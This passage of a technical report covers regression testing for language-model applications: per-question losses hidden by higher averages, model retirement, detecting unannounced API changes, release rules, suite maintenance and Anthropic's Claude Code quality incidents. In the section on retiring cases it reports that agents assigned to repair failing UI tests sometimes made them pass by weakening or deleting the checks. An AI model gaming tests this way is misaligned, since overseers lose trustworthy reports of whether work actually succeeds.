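The pattern persists in much stronger models. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) compared GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol by running each of 900 questions 50 times per model. They counted a question as reliably better or worse only if its success rate moved by at least 20 points and the change was statistically significant after a correction for the number of questions. When they shuffled the version labels 1,000 times to simulate an update with no effect, they found no changes by this procedure.

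| Update | Benchmark | Average | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Xu and Wu tested three updates on three benchmarks, and all nine comparisons showed both gains and losses. In the six where the average score rose, the updated model did reliably worse on 4.4% to 8.3% of the questions. These shares would probably be lower on an easy suite, because Xu and Wu picked benchmarks on which the models were often inconsistent.

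A single run of each question would have been a poor guide. When Xu and Wu picked one run per model at random and looked for answers that went from right to wrong, they found only 87 of the 202 reliable losses. They also found 88 other apparent losses that the full set of runs didn't confirm.

Here too, accuracy on the knowledge questions rose by 2.3 points overall from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 but fell by 3.2 points on the 57 medical questions. It also fell by 27.5 points on military science, but that slice has only four questions, so the drop is weak evidence about the subject as a whole.

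In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) found similar reversals in small open-weight models. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3 on a set of exam questions but got worse on more physics questions than it improved on. Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 but got worse on more law questions than it improved on. Cacioli reports reliable changes on 21% of all questions for Llama and 28% for Qwen, but these figures are probably too high. For Llama, a difference of two correct answers in ten counted as a reliable change. If a model has an even chance of answering a question correctly, two sets of ten runs will differ by at least that much about half the time.

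The effect of a model update also depends on the prompt. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) used language models to judge how well a passage answers a search query. When they replaced GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini, exact agreement with human grades on one dataset fell from 55.8% to 35.6% under a prompt that asks for a grade directly, but rose from 39.0% to 45.1% under a prompt that has the model first check the passage against a list of questions.

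It would be cheaper to predict which answers an update will break than to run the whole suite. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tried this with open-weight models. They call an answer that goes from right to wrong a negative flip:

```
negative flip rate = answers right before and wrong after / answers right before
```

They tested signals such as the new model's confidence and the difference between the two models' token probabilities. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while comparing the two models helped more often on harder mathematics and code. No signal was best for every task or every update. Most require access to the model's internal values, which customers of a commercial API rarely have.

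### What to record with each result

For the refund assistant, the harness might record the following with each result:

```
model       dated version requested, and the version the API reports
prompt      version number and full text, including tool descriptions
settings    reasoning effort, length limit, temperature if adjustable
code        version of the assistant and its tools
harness     version, plus the simulated customer's model and instructions
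grader      version, plus the judge's model and prompt
scenarios   version of the suite and of the starting data
```

If the model and the prompt change together and the pass rate falls, the team can't tell from the results alone which change caused the drop. They can find out by testing both the old and new models with both the old and new prompts. Suppose the old prompt scores 90% with the old model and 80% with the new one, while the new prompt scores 85% with the old model and 92% with the new one. Either change alone lowers the score, but making both raises it. A team that tested the new model only with the old prompt would have rejected the new model.

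Ma and colleagues recommend keeping earlier prompts for this reason, and storing the full text costs almost nothing.

Whether a change counts as a regression can depend on how replies are graded. Xu and Wu graded the same replies to the instruction-following questions twice. Under strict grading, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5, but when small differences in format were ignored, the gap was only 0.04 points. The strict result matters to a company whose code parses the replies, but it may not matter to one whose customers read them.

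### Pinned versions and retired models

Developers can avoid silent updates by pinning a version, which means using a dated model name that should always refer to the same model. A team can then test a new model before its customers use it, but only until the provider retires the old one.

*When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) reports that OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and Anthropic at least 60 days, while preview models from OpenAI or Google may disappear after two weeks. Kim searched GitHub for code changes that moved applications off retired models, and estimated that developers made 82% of them after the shutdown date. Two people who read a sample of these late changes classified 40% as repairs to a working service and 45% as planned changes that mentioned no breakage, so the 82% is not the share of applications that failed.

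Developers tended to act earlier when they had more notice. For Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice, 89% of the changes were late, compared with about 14% for an OpenAI interface with a year's notice. That interface also required developers to rewrite more code, which may have encouraged them to plan ahead. Only 4.5% of the messages describing these changes mentioned an evaluation or a regression suite, although developers may run tests without mentioning them.

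Some failures were hard to notice because the application caught the error and kept running. One tool for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time after its model became unavailable. An ordinary unit test can check that the application reports such an error.

Retiring a model also removes the baseline, because the team can no longer run a new scenario on it or repeat an uncertain result. As soon as the company announces a retirement date, the team should run the suite on the old model many times and save the transcripts.

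*Prompt Migration* (2025) describes a routine for moving prompts to a new model, based on work at the company Tursio. The team runs a set of migration tests on the new model and rewrites the failing prompts until every test passes. It then runs the regression tests on its current workload. If any fail, it adds them to the migration tests and starts again. Tursio's first migration took a couple of months, and the routine cut this to a couple of weeks.

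### Detecting a change that nobody announced

A company may replace a model without telling users, compress it to save money, or alter the software that runs it. Several methods detect such changes by comparing samples of output from two dates.

In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) ask a model for many short texts, such as invented reviews. They measure features like sentiment and variety of vocabulary, then use a statistical test to check whether the distributions have shifted. The method distinguished different models, but it needs many texts. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compares replies with those of a known reference. It tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and some services' replies differed more from those of Meta's published model than a completely different model's replies would have.

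Token probabilities contain more information than the text a model returns, so they allow much cheaper tests. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the letter "x" every hour, requests one token in reply, and records the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These fluctuate slightly even when the model stays the same, so the method compares averages over many requests. Over more than four months, it flagged 37 suspected changes across 189 services, but none in the 19 services from OpenAI. At GPT-4.1's prices, checking one service every hour would cost about 14 cents a year. However, only 23% of the services on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model APIs, return these probabilities.

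*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the text of the replies. It uses prompts for which the model's two most likely next tokens are almost equally probable. At temperature zero, tiny rounding differences then determine which token the model produces, so the reply varies. Even a slight change to the model tends to break the tie, and one of the two replies disappears. In 23 days of monitoring, 8 of 53 services changed. One company, Together AI, confirmed in its public change log that it had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion. The method works best at temperature zero, which some companies no longer let customers choose.

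These methods assume the company doesn't try to evade them. A dishonest company could recognize unusual test requests and send only those to the genuine model, as *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out.

A detected change isn't necessarily a regression. The probability method can detect a single step of extra training, which may have no effect on refunds. The shop can run its regression suite whenever a cheap detector finds a change. It should also run the suite on a schedule, because a detector that checks one token could miss a change that affects only longer replies.

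### A release rule for each slice

*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that the software company Verint used when replacing Claude 3 Haiku in a question-answering service with 5.3 million chats a month. The rule was to reject a candidate model if correctness measurably fell on any test set, or if response time or the share of "I don't know" answers rose significantly.

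Casey and colleagues' written rule rejects a model only on evidence of harm, but they held Amazon's Nova Lite to a stricter standard, which required evidence of benefit. Nova Lite appeared slightly more accurate than the old model on both test sets, by 0.7 and 2.4 points, but both 90% intervals extended below zero. They rejected it because they couldn't be confident that it was an improvement. With at most 200 questions per test set, many candidates show neither clear harm nor clear benefit, so a team should decide in advance which standard applies.

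The shop could set these limits for the refund assistant:

| Slice | Largest fall allowed | Minimum pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Orders above 500 | 2 points | 93% |
| Requests after the deadline | 3 points | 87% |
| Refunds the shop owes | 5 points | 85% |
| Questions about the rules | 5 points | 80% |

1. Block the release if any run breaks an absolute rule, such as paying out more than 500 without approval or changing another customer's order.
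2. Check each slice against both limits, using confidence intervals and AgentAssay's three verdicts. Block the release if any verdict is a fail, and allow it if all are passes.
3. Otherwise, run the inconclusive slices again. If the budget runs out first, a named person decides and records the reason.

The minimum prevents gradual decline. Without it, a slice could drop four points in each of five releases, from 88% to 68%, even though each drop was within the five-point limit.

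Stricter limits catch more losses but also block more good changes. Suppose a suite has ten slices, each with a true pass rate of 90%, and the team uses a simpler rule that blocks a release if the observed pass rate of any slice falls by more than a set amount. The approximate results are:

| Runs per slice and version | Blocks a fall above | Harmless changes blocked | Real 10-point fall in one slice caught |
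|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 points | 72% | 84% |
| 100 | 10 points | 9% | 50% |
| 400 | 5 points | 9% | 98% |

The last column counts only alarms from the slice that fell. With 100 runs, the tighter limit blocks most harmless changes, and the looser one misses half of the serious losses. More runs improve both figures, so it makes sense to add them to the slices where a mistake would do the most harm and accept looser limits elsewhere.

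How much a loss matters depends on what each failure costs. In the shop's first comparison, the new model passed a total of 30 more scenarios across three slices and 16 fewer in the large-order slice. If the suite reflects real traffic, the new model is worse for the shop when a mistake on a large order costs more than about twice as much as any other mistake. A wrongly approved refund of 900 probably costs far more than that, so the shop should block this version even though the average rose.

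The shop could still benefit from the new version by blocking it only for orders above 500. Ordinary code can read the price of an order, so it could send those orders to the old model and everything else to the new one. Sheng and Lu tested a similar fallback that used their signals to pick out risky questions. The shop would have to test and maintain two combinations of model and prompt, and the arrangement would end when the company retired the old model.

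Before the retirement date, the shop can compare each candidate with the current assistant and reject them all. After that date, the current assistant will no longer work, so the shop has to choose the best available candidate and add safeguards for any slice of cases where it still falls short, for example by having a person handle every order above 500.

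## How does a suite grow, and how is it kept useful?

The shop noticed the new model's trouble with orders above 500 only because somebody had written scenarios about large orders. A suite can't detect lost behaviour that no scenario tests, so teams add a case whenever the tool fails in a way the suite missed. Adding cases isn't enough to keep a suite useful, because old cases go out of date, and a developer who tunes a prompt against the same cases for months may end up with a tool that works better on them than with real customers.

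### The first cases

Anthropic recommends starting a suite with 20 to 50 simple scenarios taken from real failures. Teams often put off building one because they think they need hundreds. Good sources are the checks developers already make by hand before a release, the bug tracker and the support queue. The problems that affect users most should come first. Waiting makes the work harder, because product requirements translate easily into test cases early on, but later the team has to work out from a live system what was supposed to count as success.

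Some early cases will describe things the tool can't do yet. Anthropic keeps these capability cases apart from regression cases, because a low pass rate is normal for the first kind but signals a problem in the second. Once developers have improved the tool enough, a capability case can "graduate" to the regression suite, which should pass nearly 100% of the time.

A case shouldn't move into the regression suite after a good result from just one version. Suppose the refund assistant learns to split a refund between a gift card and a bank card, and passes that case in all 20 runs. Its true pass rate could still be as low as 84%. If it is, the case will soon start failing in the regression suite, and the team will look for a regression that never happened. Waiting for good results from several successive versions reduces this risk.

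### From a complaint to a permanent case

Suppose Omar buys a jacket on 30 January, exchanges it for a larger size on 25 February, and asks for a refund on 14 March. The assistant refuses because the purchase is 43 days old. Omar complains that he has had the larger jacket for only 17 days.

The developer first tries to reproduce the failure by loading Omar's orders, the date, and the versions of the model and prompt that were in use. The assistant refuses in eight runs out of ten. If the failure happened in only one run out of 20, the developer would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

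Rerunning an agent may never recreate the exact incident. *Chronicle* (2026) describes a method that records an agent's exchanges with its model and tools, then runs new code at chosen points and supplies the recorded results everywhere else. On six recorded failures, full replay reproduced each run identically 20 times without calling the model. The resulting tests flagged every unfixed version and accepted the fixes. This works well when the fix is in the code, such as a new check before a payment. Omar's problem may lie in the prompt, and testing a changed prompt requires running the real model again.

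Next, the developer reduces the case. Omar's conversation had eleven messages, and the account had nine orders. The developer repeatedly removes part of this, reruns the case ten times because a single run could mislead, and keeps the removal if the assistant still refuses about as often. Eventually only one exchanged jacket and a one-sentence request are left, with none of Omar's personal details.

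Two staff members then judge the right outcome separately, and they disagree. One counts the 30 days from the purchase and the other from the exchange. The complaint has shown that the shop's rules don't specify which date counts, and nobody can write a fair test until a manager settles it. The manager decides that an exchange restarts the 30 days for that item.

The developer adds scenarios that are close variants of Omar's case but have different right outcomes, then tries the instruction "Be generous with the deadline if a customer has had a problem with an item." It fixes Omar's case but causes wrong refunds in other scenarios. A more precise instruction ("If a customer exchanged an item, count that item's 30 days from the exchange") works better. The table shows how many runs out of ten had the right outcome.

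| Case | Right outcome | Old prompt | First fix | Second fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacket exchanged 17 days ago | Refund | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Jacket exchanged 35 days ago | No refund | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Jacket bought 43 days ago, never exchanged | No refund | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Jacket bought 43 days ago, other item exchanged | No refund | 10 | 4 | 10 |

The old prompt has to fail the first case, because otherwise the case wouldn't test what went wrong. The developer then adds a few rewordings of the request, runs the rest of the suite, and stores the case with a note of the complaint, the rule the case depends on and the team responsible.

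In its teaching material for Claude Code, Anthropic gives this job to the team that owned the incident, and the test then stays in the suite. Anthropic also suggests tracking how long an incident takes to become a permanent test, and comparing the number of regressions caught before release with the number found afterwards. People outside engineering can contribute too. At Anthropic, a dedicated team maintains the testing infrastructure, while product teams and subject experts write most of the cases.

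### When a model proposes the cases

A developer can easily overlook a variant such as the customer who exchanged a different item. AdaTest was an early system that used a language model to suggest more cases. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) reports trials of it on programs such as sentiment classifiers. The user starts with a few tests on one topic. AdaTest puts about seven of them into a prompt for GPT-3, which writes dozens of similar ones. AdaTest then runs these on the classifier and sorts them by how badly the classifier does. The user reads only the top few and keeps the valid ones, which go into the next prompt.

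Each round moves closer to a failure. One user began with "This is not good", which the classifier correctly rated negative. A few suggestions later, the user reached "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which the classifier rated positive with a confidence of 0.94.

Ten experts found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. Twenty-four people without technical training found about ten times as many with AdaTest as with a simpler tool, but they always used AdaTest second, so practice may explain part of the difference. The tests this second group wrote about their own political side proved valid twice as often as those they wrote by imagining the other side's view. This is a good reason to involve people who know the customers.

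AdaTest also had an outer loop for repairs, in which developers trained the classifier on the failed tests and then searched for new failures. Microsoft's *Partnering people with large language models to find and fix bugs* describes a classifier that had labelled neutral statements about immigration as negative. After the repair, it passed those tests but called nearly every statement about immigration neutral, including hostile ones. Only new tests revealed this, and a second round of training corrected it. In another trial, a team had spent three months on a program that finds to-do items in meeting notes. Four hours with AdaTest raised its F1 score, which combines the share of real items found with the share of flagged items that are real, from 0.66 to 0.77 on unseen data.

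The models in these studies are old, but later work builds on the method. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) describes AdaTest++, which displays the topics as a tree of folders and adds a "Not sure" option for judging results. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) applies the idea to tools built on prompts. People alternate between extending the test set and refining the prompt, and write down the application's rules as they discover them through the cases.

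*Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (Rehan, 2026) describes a more automated process, in which a person writes a specification, one model turns it into tests, and another edits the prompt until the tests pass. Every expected result has to follow from a specific clause of the specification. The model that wrote the tests avoided hostile and profane messages, so people still have to supply those.

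Somebody should check the expected results of proposed cases, particularly if a model derived them from the tool's existing behaviour. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) examined this problem in ordinary code by planting faults in past code changes and having models write tests for the faulty versions. Between 8.4% and 16.9% of the faults had a test that required the faulty behaviour, and most of these survived to the end of the project history studied. Tests that a model wrote from the refund assistant's old transcripts would likewise have required it to refuse Omar.

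### What growth costs

A team that starts with 40 cases and adds one a week will have about 200 after three years. Running each case five times takes 1,000 runs per check. By Bhardwaj's figures, those runs would cost about $30 for short tasks but at least $5,000 for complex agents. A larger suite also produces more false alarms. Many teams will therefore want to run a small set after every change and the full suite overnight or before a release.

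Duplicate cases cost money to run and add little information. They also distort the average pass rate. If ten customers complain about exchanges and the team adds a case for each, the exchange rule gets ten times the weight of a rule with one case. The team can keep the clearest case, add a case for any complaint that involves a different rule, and record the number of complaints as a sign of how much the problem matters.

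Expected outcomes go out of date when the rules change. If the shop extends its deadline from 30 to 45 days, the right outcome for a jacket bought 43 days ago changes from a refusal to a refund. The team can use the note of which rule each case depends on to find and correct the affected cases before it edits the prompt. If it doesn't correct them, a correct new version will appear to have regressed. The team also has to regrade the old transcripts of those cases before using them as a baseline.

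Two cases can also contradict each other. In Rehan's experiments, 5 of 12 attempts to adapt a prompt to changed requirements failed, two because the tests conflicted and three because the model ran out of tries. Getting one test to pass often made another fail, and fixing that one broke the first again. Rehan attributes this to ambiguous wording in the specification. At the shop, one case might count the day of purchase as day one and another as day zero. Somebody then has to decide how the shop counts, because more prompt editing won't resolve the conflict.

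A saturated case is one that the tool always passes. It can no longer show improvement, so a suite full of such cases can fail to show that a new model is better. Anthropic reports that the code-review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because its single-step coding tests missed the model's gains on longer tasks. Qodo then built harder tests. A saturated case may still be useful for catching regressions, so the shop could run it less often and keep it for as long as the rule behind it applies.

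Retiring a case should require a written reason, such as that it duplicates another case or tests an abandoned rule, and the approval of someone other than the person who needs the suite to pass. An automated agent can't safely make this decision alone. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) describes agents assigned to repair failing user-interface tests. In some cases they got a passing result by weakening what the test checked or by deleting it.

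### Choosing what to run first

If the full suite is too expensive to run after every change, the team can start with the cases most likely to have regressed. CASPER, the program by Muse and colleagues, prioritizes the slices of a suite most likely to have regressed. They tested it on an agent that fixes bugs in open-source software, using the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

1. CASPER takes the old version's results on all the tasks and reduces each transcript to ten numbers, such as the share of steps spent on testing and how far the edits concentrate on one file.
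2. An evolutionary search forms the slices. It starts with random groupings, keeps the better ones, and repeatedly combines and alters them. A good slice contains tasks with similar numbers and the same result (nearly all passes or nearly all failures), and differs from the other slices. Each contains between 5 and 19 tasks.
3. The new version attempts one to four tasks from each slice.
4. A classifier trained on other changes predicts whether each slice got worse, got better or stayed the same. It uses the change in the sampled tasks' failure rate and the share of the slice they represent.
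5. CASPER ranks the slices that probably got worse first, then those that got better, then the rest. Within each group, it uses the new transcripts to estimate how much the risk of failure has changed, and puts the largest changes first.

The researchers scored each ranking by plotting the share of regressed slices found against the share of slices checked and measuring the area under the curve. The table shows how much larger this area was than the area for a random order.

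| Change | One task per slice | Four tasks per slice |
|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 7.7% | 36.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.5% | 46.2% |
| First change of prompt | 34.0% | 43.1% |
| Second change of prompt | 27.5% | 43.9% |

The largest gain, 49.5%, came from the first prompt change with three tasks per slice. These figures favour CASPER because Muse and colleagues reported the best of 12 variants for each change and evaluated the rankings on sets with equal numbers of regressed and non-regressed slices. The score also doesn't account for the sampled runs. Sampling four tasks from each of the 52 slices takes 208 runs, over 40% of the suite. In the smallest slices, the agent has already attempted four of the five tasks, so the ranking has little left to predict. The gains with one task per slice are more informative about the method.

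Random order is also a weak baseline. A slice whose tasks all failed on the old version can't get worse, so checking the slices that had some successes first would probably find regressions sooner than chance. The study doesn't include that comparison.

CASPER would need different signals for a refund assistant, because several of its ten concern files and code. Its slices also group tasks by how the agent behaved, so they may not match the categories used in a release rule, such as orders above 500. More simply, a shop with named slices could run a few cases from each, then the rest of any slice with an unexpected failure. The shop would still need to run the full suite before a release.

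### Tuning to the visible cases

A suite gradually loses value as a measure when developers use it to choose between prompts, partly because luck affects which prompt scores best. Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts on 50 scenarios, running each scenario once per prompt, and each prompt has an 80% chance of passing each scenario. The best of the 20 will still score about 90%. Running that prompt again reveals the luck, because its score will fall back to around 80%.

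Overfitting, where a change suits the visible cases but not others like them, is harder to notice. If the developer adds "Refund shoes that don't fit", Dana's scenario will pass in every run. The instruction does harm only when somebody asks about shoes bought 45 days ago. Copying a test conversation into the prompt as an example has a similar effect, because the assistant has then seen the answer.

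The usual remedy is to hold some cases back. In Rehan's experiments, the model that edited the prompt had access to only 40% to 70% of the tests, and the rest were on storage it couldn't reach. Once the edited agents passed every visible test, they passed an average of 97% of the hidden tests for the original requirements. After the requirements changed, the average was 78%, and the customer-support agent passed only 62.5%. The revised agents still passed 97% of a separate set of tests for old behaviour that should have stayed the same, so most of the failures seem to have involved the new requirements.

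The gap between visible and hidden results may partly reflect difficulty rather than overfitting, because the visible tests included the basic case for each rule, while the hidden ones were mostly rewordings, boundary values and changed conditions. A random split would give a fairer comparison. Small sets also make the gap uncertain. If an assistant passes 95% of 50 visible cases and 85% of 50 hidden ones, the 10-point difference has a standard error of about 6 points.

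A case is no longer hidden once developers have used it to choose a prompt. If the team reads a failure and fixes it, that case belongs with the visible ones, as Rehan recommends for real use. The team then needs a new hidden case, and recent conversations are the best source because they show what customers ask now, including requests nobody imagined when the suite was new. Anthropic suggests reading a sample of transcripts every week, and some of these can become hidden cases.

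Rewording a case takes less work than writing a new one, but a hidden rewording of a visible case tests only whether the fix depends on the wording. To test whether the assistant can handle a new situation, the team should keep the versions of each case together, either all visible or all hidden.

### Breaking the prompt on purpose

If every case passes, either the tool works well or the suite is too weak to notice its faults. Mutation testing helps tell these apart. In ordinary software, a program makes a small deliberate error in the code, such as replacing "less than" with "greater than", and reruns the tests. The altered version is a mutant, and the tests kill it if at least one of them fails. For a tool built on a language model, the tester can delete or alter an instruction in the developer's prompt. The shop might get these invented results:

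| Change to the prompt | What the suite shows |
|---|---|
| Delete the rule about approval above 500 | Scenarios with large orders fail |
| Replace "30 days" with "60 days" | Scenarios with late requests fail |
| Delete "Never discuss another customer's order" | Everything passes |

The third mutant survives, perhaps because no scenario includes a question about another customer's order, or perhaps because the model refuses such requests even without the instruction. The tester can find out which by writing a scenario in which a customer asks what a neighbour bought. If the altered assistant reveals the purchase, the suite was missing that scenario and the tester can add it.

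Rehan automated this check. A model receives the finished prompt and a description of a plausible mistake, such as skipping the identity check, and rewrites the prompt to introduce that mistake. A separate test checks whether the behaviour changed. If it hasn't after five attempts, the mutant doesn't count.

```
mutation score = mutants that make at least one visible test fail
                 / mutants that really change the behaviour
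```

About 87% of the intended mistakes took effect. The suites for the original requirements scored between 86% and 100% on average, depending on the agent. One mutant that let a data-analysis agent invent numbers survived in one of three trials. Another, which let an agent for computer outages skip looking up the written procedure, survived in both trials that got that far. The later suites killed every mutant. Rehan warns that excluding mutants that had no effect may hide some real gaps.

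These scores may also be too high because a chance failure counts as a kill. With 47 tests that each pass 99% of the time, at least one will fail in 38% of runs of the suite even if nobody changes the prompt. Bhardwaj therefore compares repeated runs of the mutant with repeated runs of the original. The mutant counts as killed if a scenario's verdict changes, its pass rate changes by a significant and sufficiently large amount, or the distribution of outputs shifts. The last condition is too broad for judging a regression suite, because a shift isn't necessarily a fault.

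Bhardwaj's list of mutations also includes replacing words with synonyms, reordering instructions and adding irrelevant text. A good assistant should tolerate most of these. If replacing "summarize" with "condense" makes a scenario fail, the tester learns that the assistant is fragile but learns little about whether the suite is complete. Deleting instructions is more useful for finding missing cases.

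The number of runs limits how often a team can do this. Testing ten mutants on 50 scenarios, 20 times each, takes 10,000 runs. A team can start with the few instructions whose loss would do the most harm and run only the scenarios that should fail without them. It should repeat the test when it changes models, because an instruction that had no effect on the old model may affect the new one.

Developers also create such mutants by accident. In Anthropic's teaching example, a developer at an insurer shortens a coding agent's instruction file by deleting a line that tells the agent not to log whole requests or responses. The line looks redundant because other safeguards already keep fields marked as personal out of the logs. Without it, the agent logs a whole response, including an unmarked field with a customer's name and phone number. Four of the five checks in the relevant test pass, including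 the insurer's own privacy check. The fifth, which checks for logged responses, fails, so the developer has to restore the line before the change can go through.

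## Do these suites catch regressions in practice?

The insurer's suite stopped a harmful change to the prompt, but that was a teaching example. The record from real products is more mixed. In the two best-documented cases, from Anthropic and OpenAI, harmful changes passed the tests or went ahead despite a warning, and the damage became clear only once the public was using them. Companies have little reason to write about bad changes that their suites stopped, so the public record probably makes suites look worse than they are. Many teams have no such suite.

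### How common the suites are

In *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 39 frameworks (reusable code for building agents) and 439 applications that use them. They collected about 127,000 tests from these projects in mid-2025, read a sample of 759, and noted which part of the software each one checked.

| Part under test | Frameworks | Applications |
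|---|---|---|
| Tools, parsers, databases and similar code | 29.7% | 39.2% |
| The model | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| Prompts | about 1% | about 1% |

Most of the other tests also covered ordinary code, such as workflows, logs and time limits. In older machine-learning projects, by comparison, 24% to 30% of the testing effort went into the model. About 1% of the applications' tests and none of the frameworks' tests used DeepEval, a library of model judges. The researchers found no systematic rewording of prompts and no formal rule for combining the results of several runs. They suggest this is partly because a leading reasoning model used as a judge can cost $79 per 1,000 verdicts, and partly because developers are used to tests that give the same result every time.

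The 1% figure probably understates how much developers test their prompts. Hasan and colleagues searched for Python files whose names begin with "test_", but many scenario suites are data files run by a separate program. Ten applications also supplied about 70% of the tests from applications, and the sample kept that proportion, so the percentages mostly describe those ten. The study also doesn't measure how many projects have tests, because it excluded 705 of the 1,144 otherwise eligible applications for having fewer than two test files.

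In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) counted projects instead of tests. Of 157 popular open-source agent projects in May 2026, 87.3% had conventional tests, 60.5% had tests related to security or safety, and 49.7% had evaluations, benchmarks or adversarial tests. Only eight projects (5.1%) had tests for adversarial input, such as web page text written to give the agent new instructions. These results are compatible with the earlier ones, because a project with a thousand conventional tests and one evaluation script counts towards the 49.7%.

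Counting files can't establish whether the tests work. The files don't record how often anyone runs them, whether a failure stops a release, or how many regressions they have caught, so a benchmark run once for a launch announcement looks much like a suite that blocks every faulty release. Companies may also keep their suites private. Dai and colleagues therefore present their counts as a record of visible practices, not of how well those practices work.

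*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) used interviews to study 20 deployed agents, 15 of which had no curated set of tasks with expected outputs. Their teams relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which give two versions to different groups of users and compare the results. In a related survey of 31 respondents, 74% had people check the agent's output and 52% used a language model to judge it. Some teams had spent months collecting and labelling cases. A mistake by an AI agent used in insurance might come to light long afterwards, through a financial loss or a delayed approval.

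*AlphaEval* (2026) reports a survey of 27 companies with AI products. Of these, 63% had little confidence that model updates improved their products, 26% had no explicit criteria for evaluation, and 70% left testing to developers as a side task. The sample is small, but it suggests that running a scenario suite before every release is still unusual.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic has such suites, so its failures are better evidence of the limits of suites than failures at a company without any. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, dated April 23, attributes the complaints to three separate changes.

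| Change | In use | Result of testing before release |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | March 4 to April 7 | Slightly worse results, much shorter waits |
| Removal of old reasoning after a pause | March 26 to April 10 | No fault found |
| Length limit in the developer's prompt | April 16 to April 20 | No fault found |

The effort setting controls how long Claude Opus 4.6 reasons. At the high setting, it sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. Anthropic's tests showed that medium effort gave slightly worse results on most tasks but was much faster, so the company made it the default.

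Many users disagreed. Anthropic first made the setting more visible so people could raise it themselves, but most stayed with the default. On April 7 it restored high effort, and it has since called lowering it "the wrong tradeoff". More scenarios wouldn't have shown whether the trade was worthwhile, because a pass rate doesn't measure how much quality users will give up for speed. An average can also hide a larger loss on the hardest tasks, where long reasoning should help most. For any change that might trade quality for something else, Anthropic now plans a broader set of evaluations, a waiting period and a gradual release.

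The second change had a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation as a record of why it made each edit. Developers wanted to remove old reasoning once when a session resumed after more than an hour's pause, to make resuming cheaper, but the program removed it again on every later turn. Claude became forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. Users also reached their usage limits sooner, probably because the shortened conversations no longer matched the copies the server had stored to avoid repeating work.

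This error got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One ran only on internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which happened to suppress the error in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested public builds. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

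A scenario suite could easily miss this. If every run starts with a new session and finishes within minutes, no session ever sits idle for an hour. But the fault was in ordinary code, so a test with a scripted model and an adjustable clock could have exposed it. Here is an illustration:

```python
def test_old_reasoning_is_removed_only_once():
    session = Session(model=ScriptedModel(), clock=clock)
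    session.send("Fix the login page")
    clock.advance(minutes=61)
    session.send("Go on")
    session.send("Now add a test")
    removed = [r.removes_old_reasoning for r in session.requests]
    assert removed == [False, True, False]
```

The faulty version would produce `[False, True, True]` every time. The test needs the last message because the correct and faulty versions behave the same on the first message after the pause. The test takes little effort, but somebody has to think of a user who returns after a pause and sends two messages.

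Anthropic responded by having more of its staff use exactly the same version as the public. It also improved its automated code review. When engineers gave the faulty change and all the relevant code to Claude Opus 4.7, the model found the error, while Opus 4.6 did not, so Anthropic is giving the review tool access to more of the surrounding code.

The third change was to the developer's prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so developers added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. The team tested the change internally for several weeks and found no regressions in the evaluations it had chosen. The instruction was released with Opus 4.7 on April 16, so users who noticed worse code couldn't tell whether the new model or the prompt had caused it.

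While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed that the length limit lowered performance by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the limit on April 20. It now runs a broad suite on each model for every change to Claude Code's prompt and continues to test the effect of individual lines. It has also built tools that make prompt changes easier to review, and told its developers to apply model-specific instructions only to the model they are meant for.

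Anthropic doesn't report how many tasks the evaluation contained or whether the 3% means percentage points. A drop this small is hard to detect. By the same formula as before, detecting a fall from 90% to 87% takes about 1,900 runs of each version. With many evaluations, one such drop could also be chance, but its appearance in two models makes that less likely. Anthropic concluded that the instruction, combined with other prompt changes, had harmed code quality.

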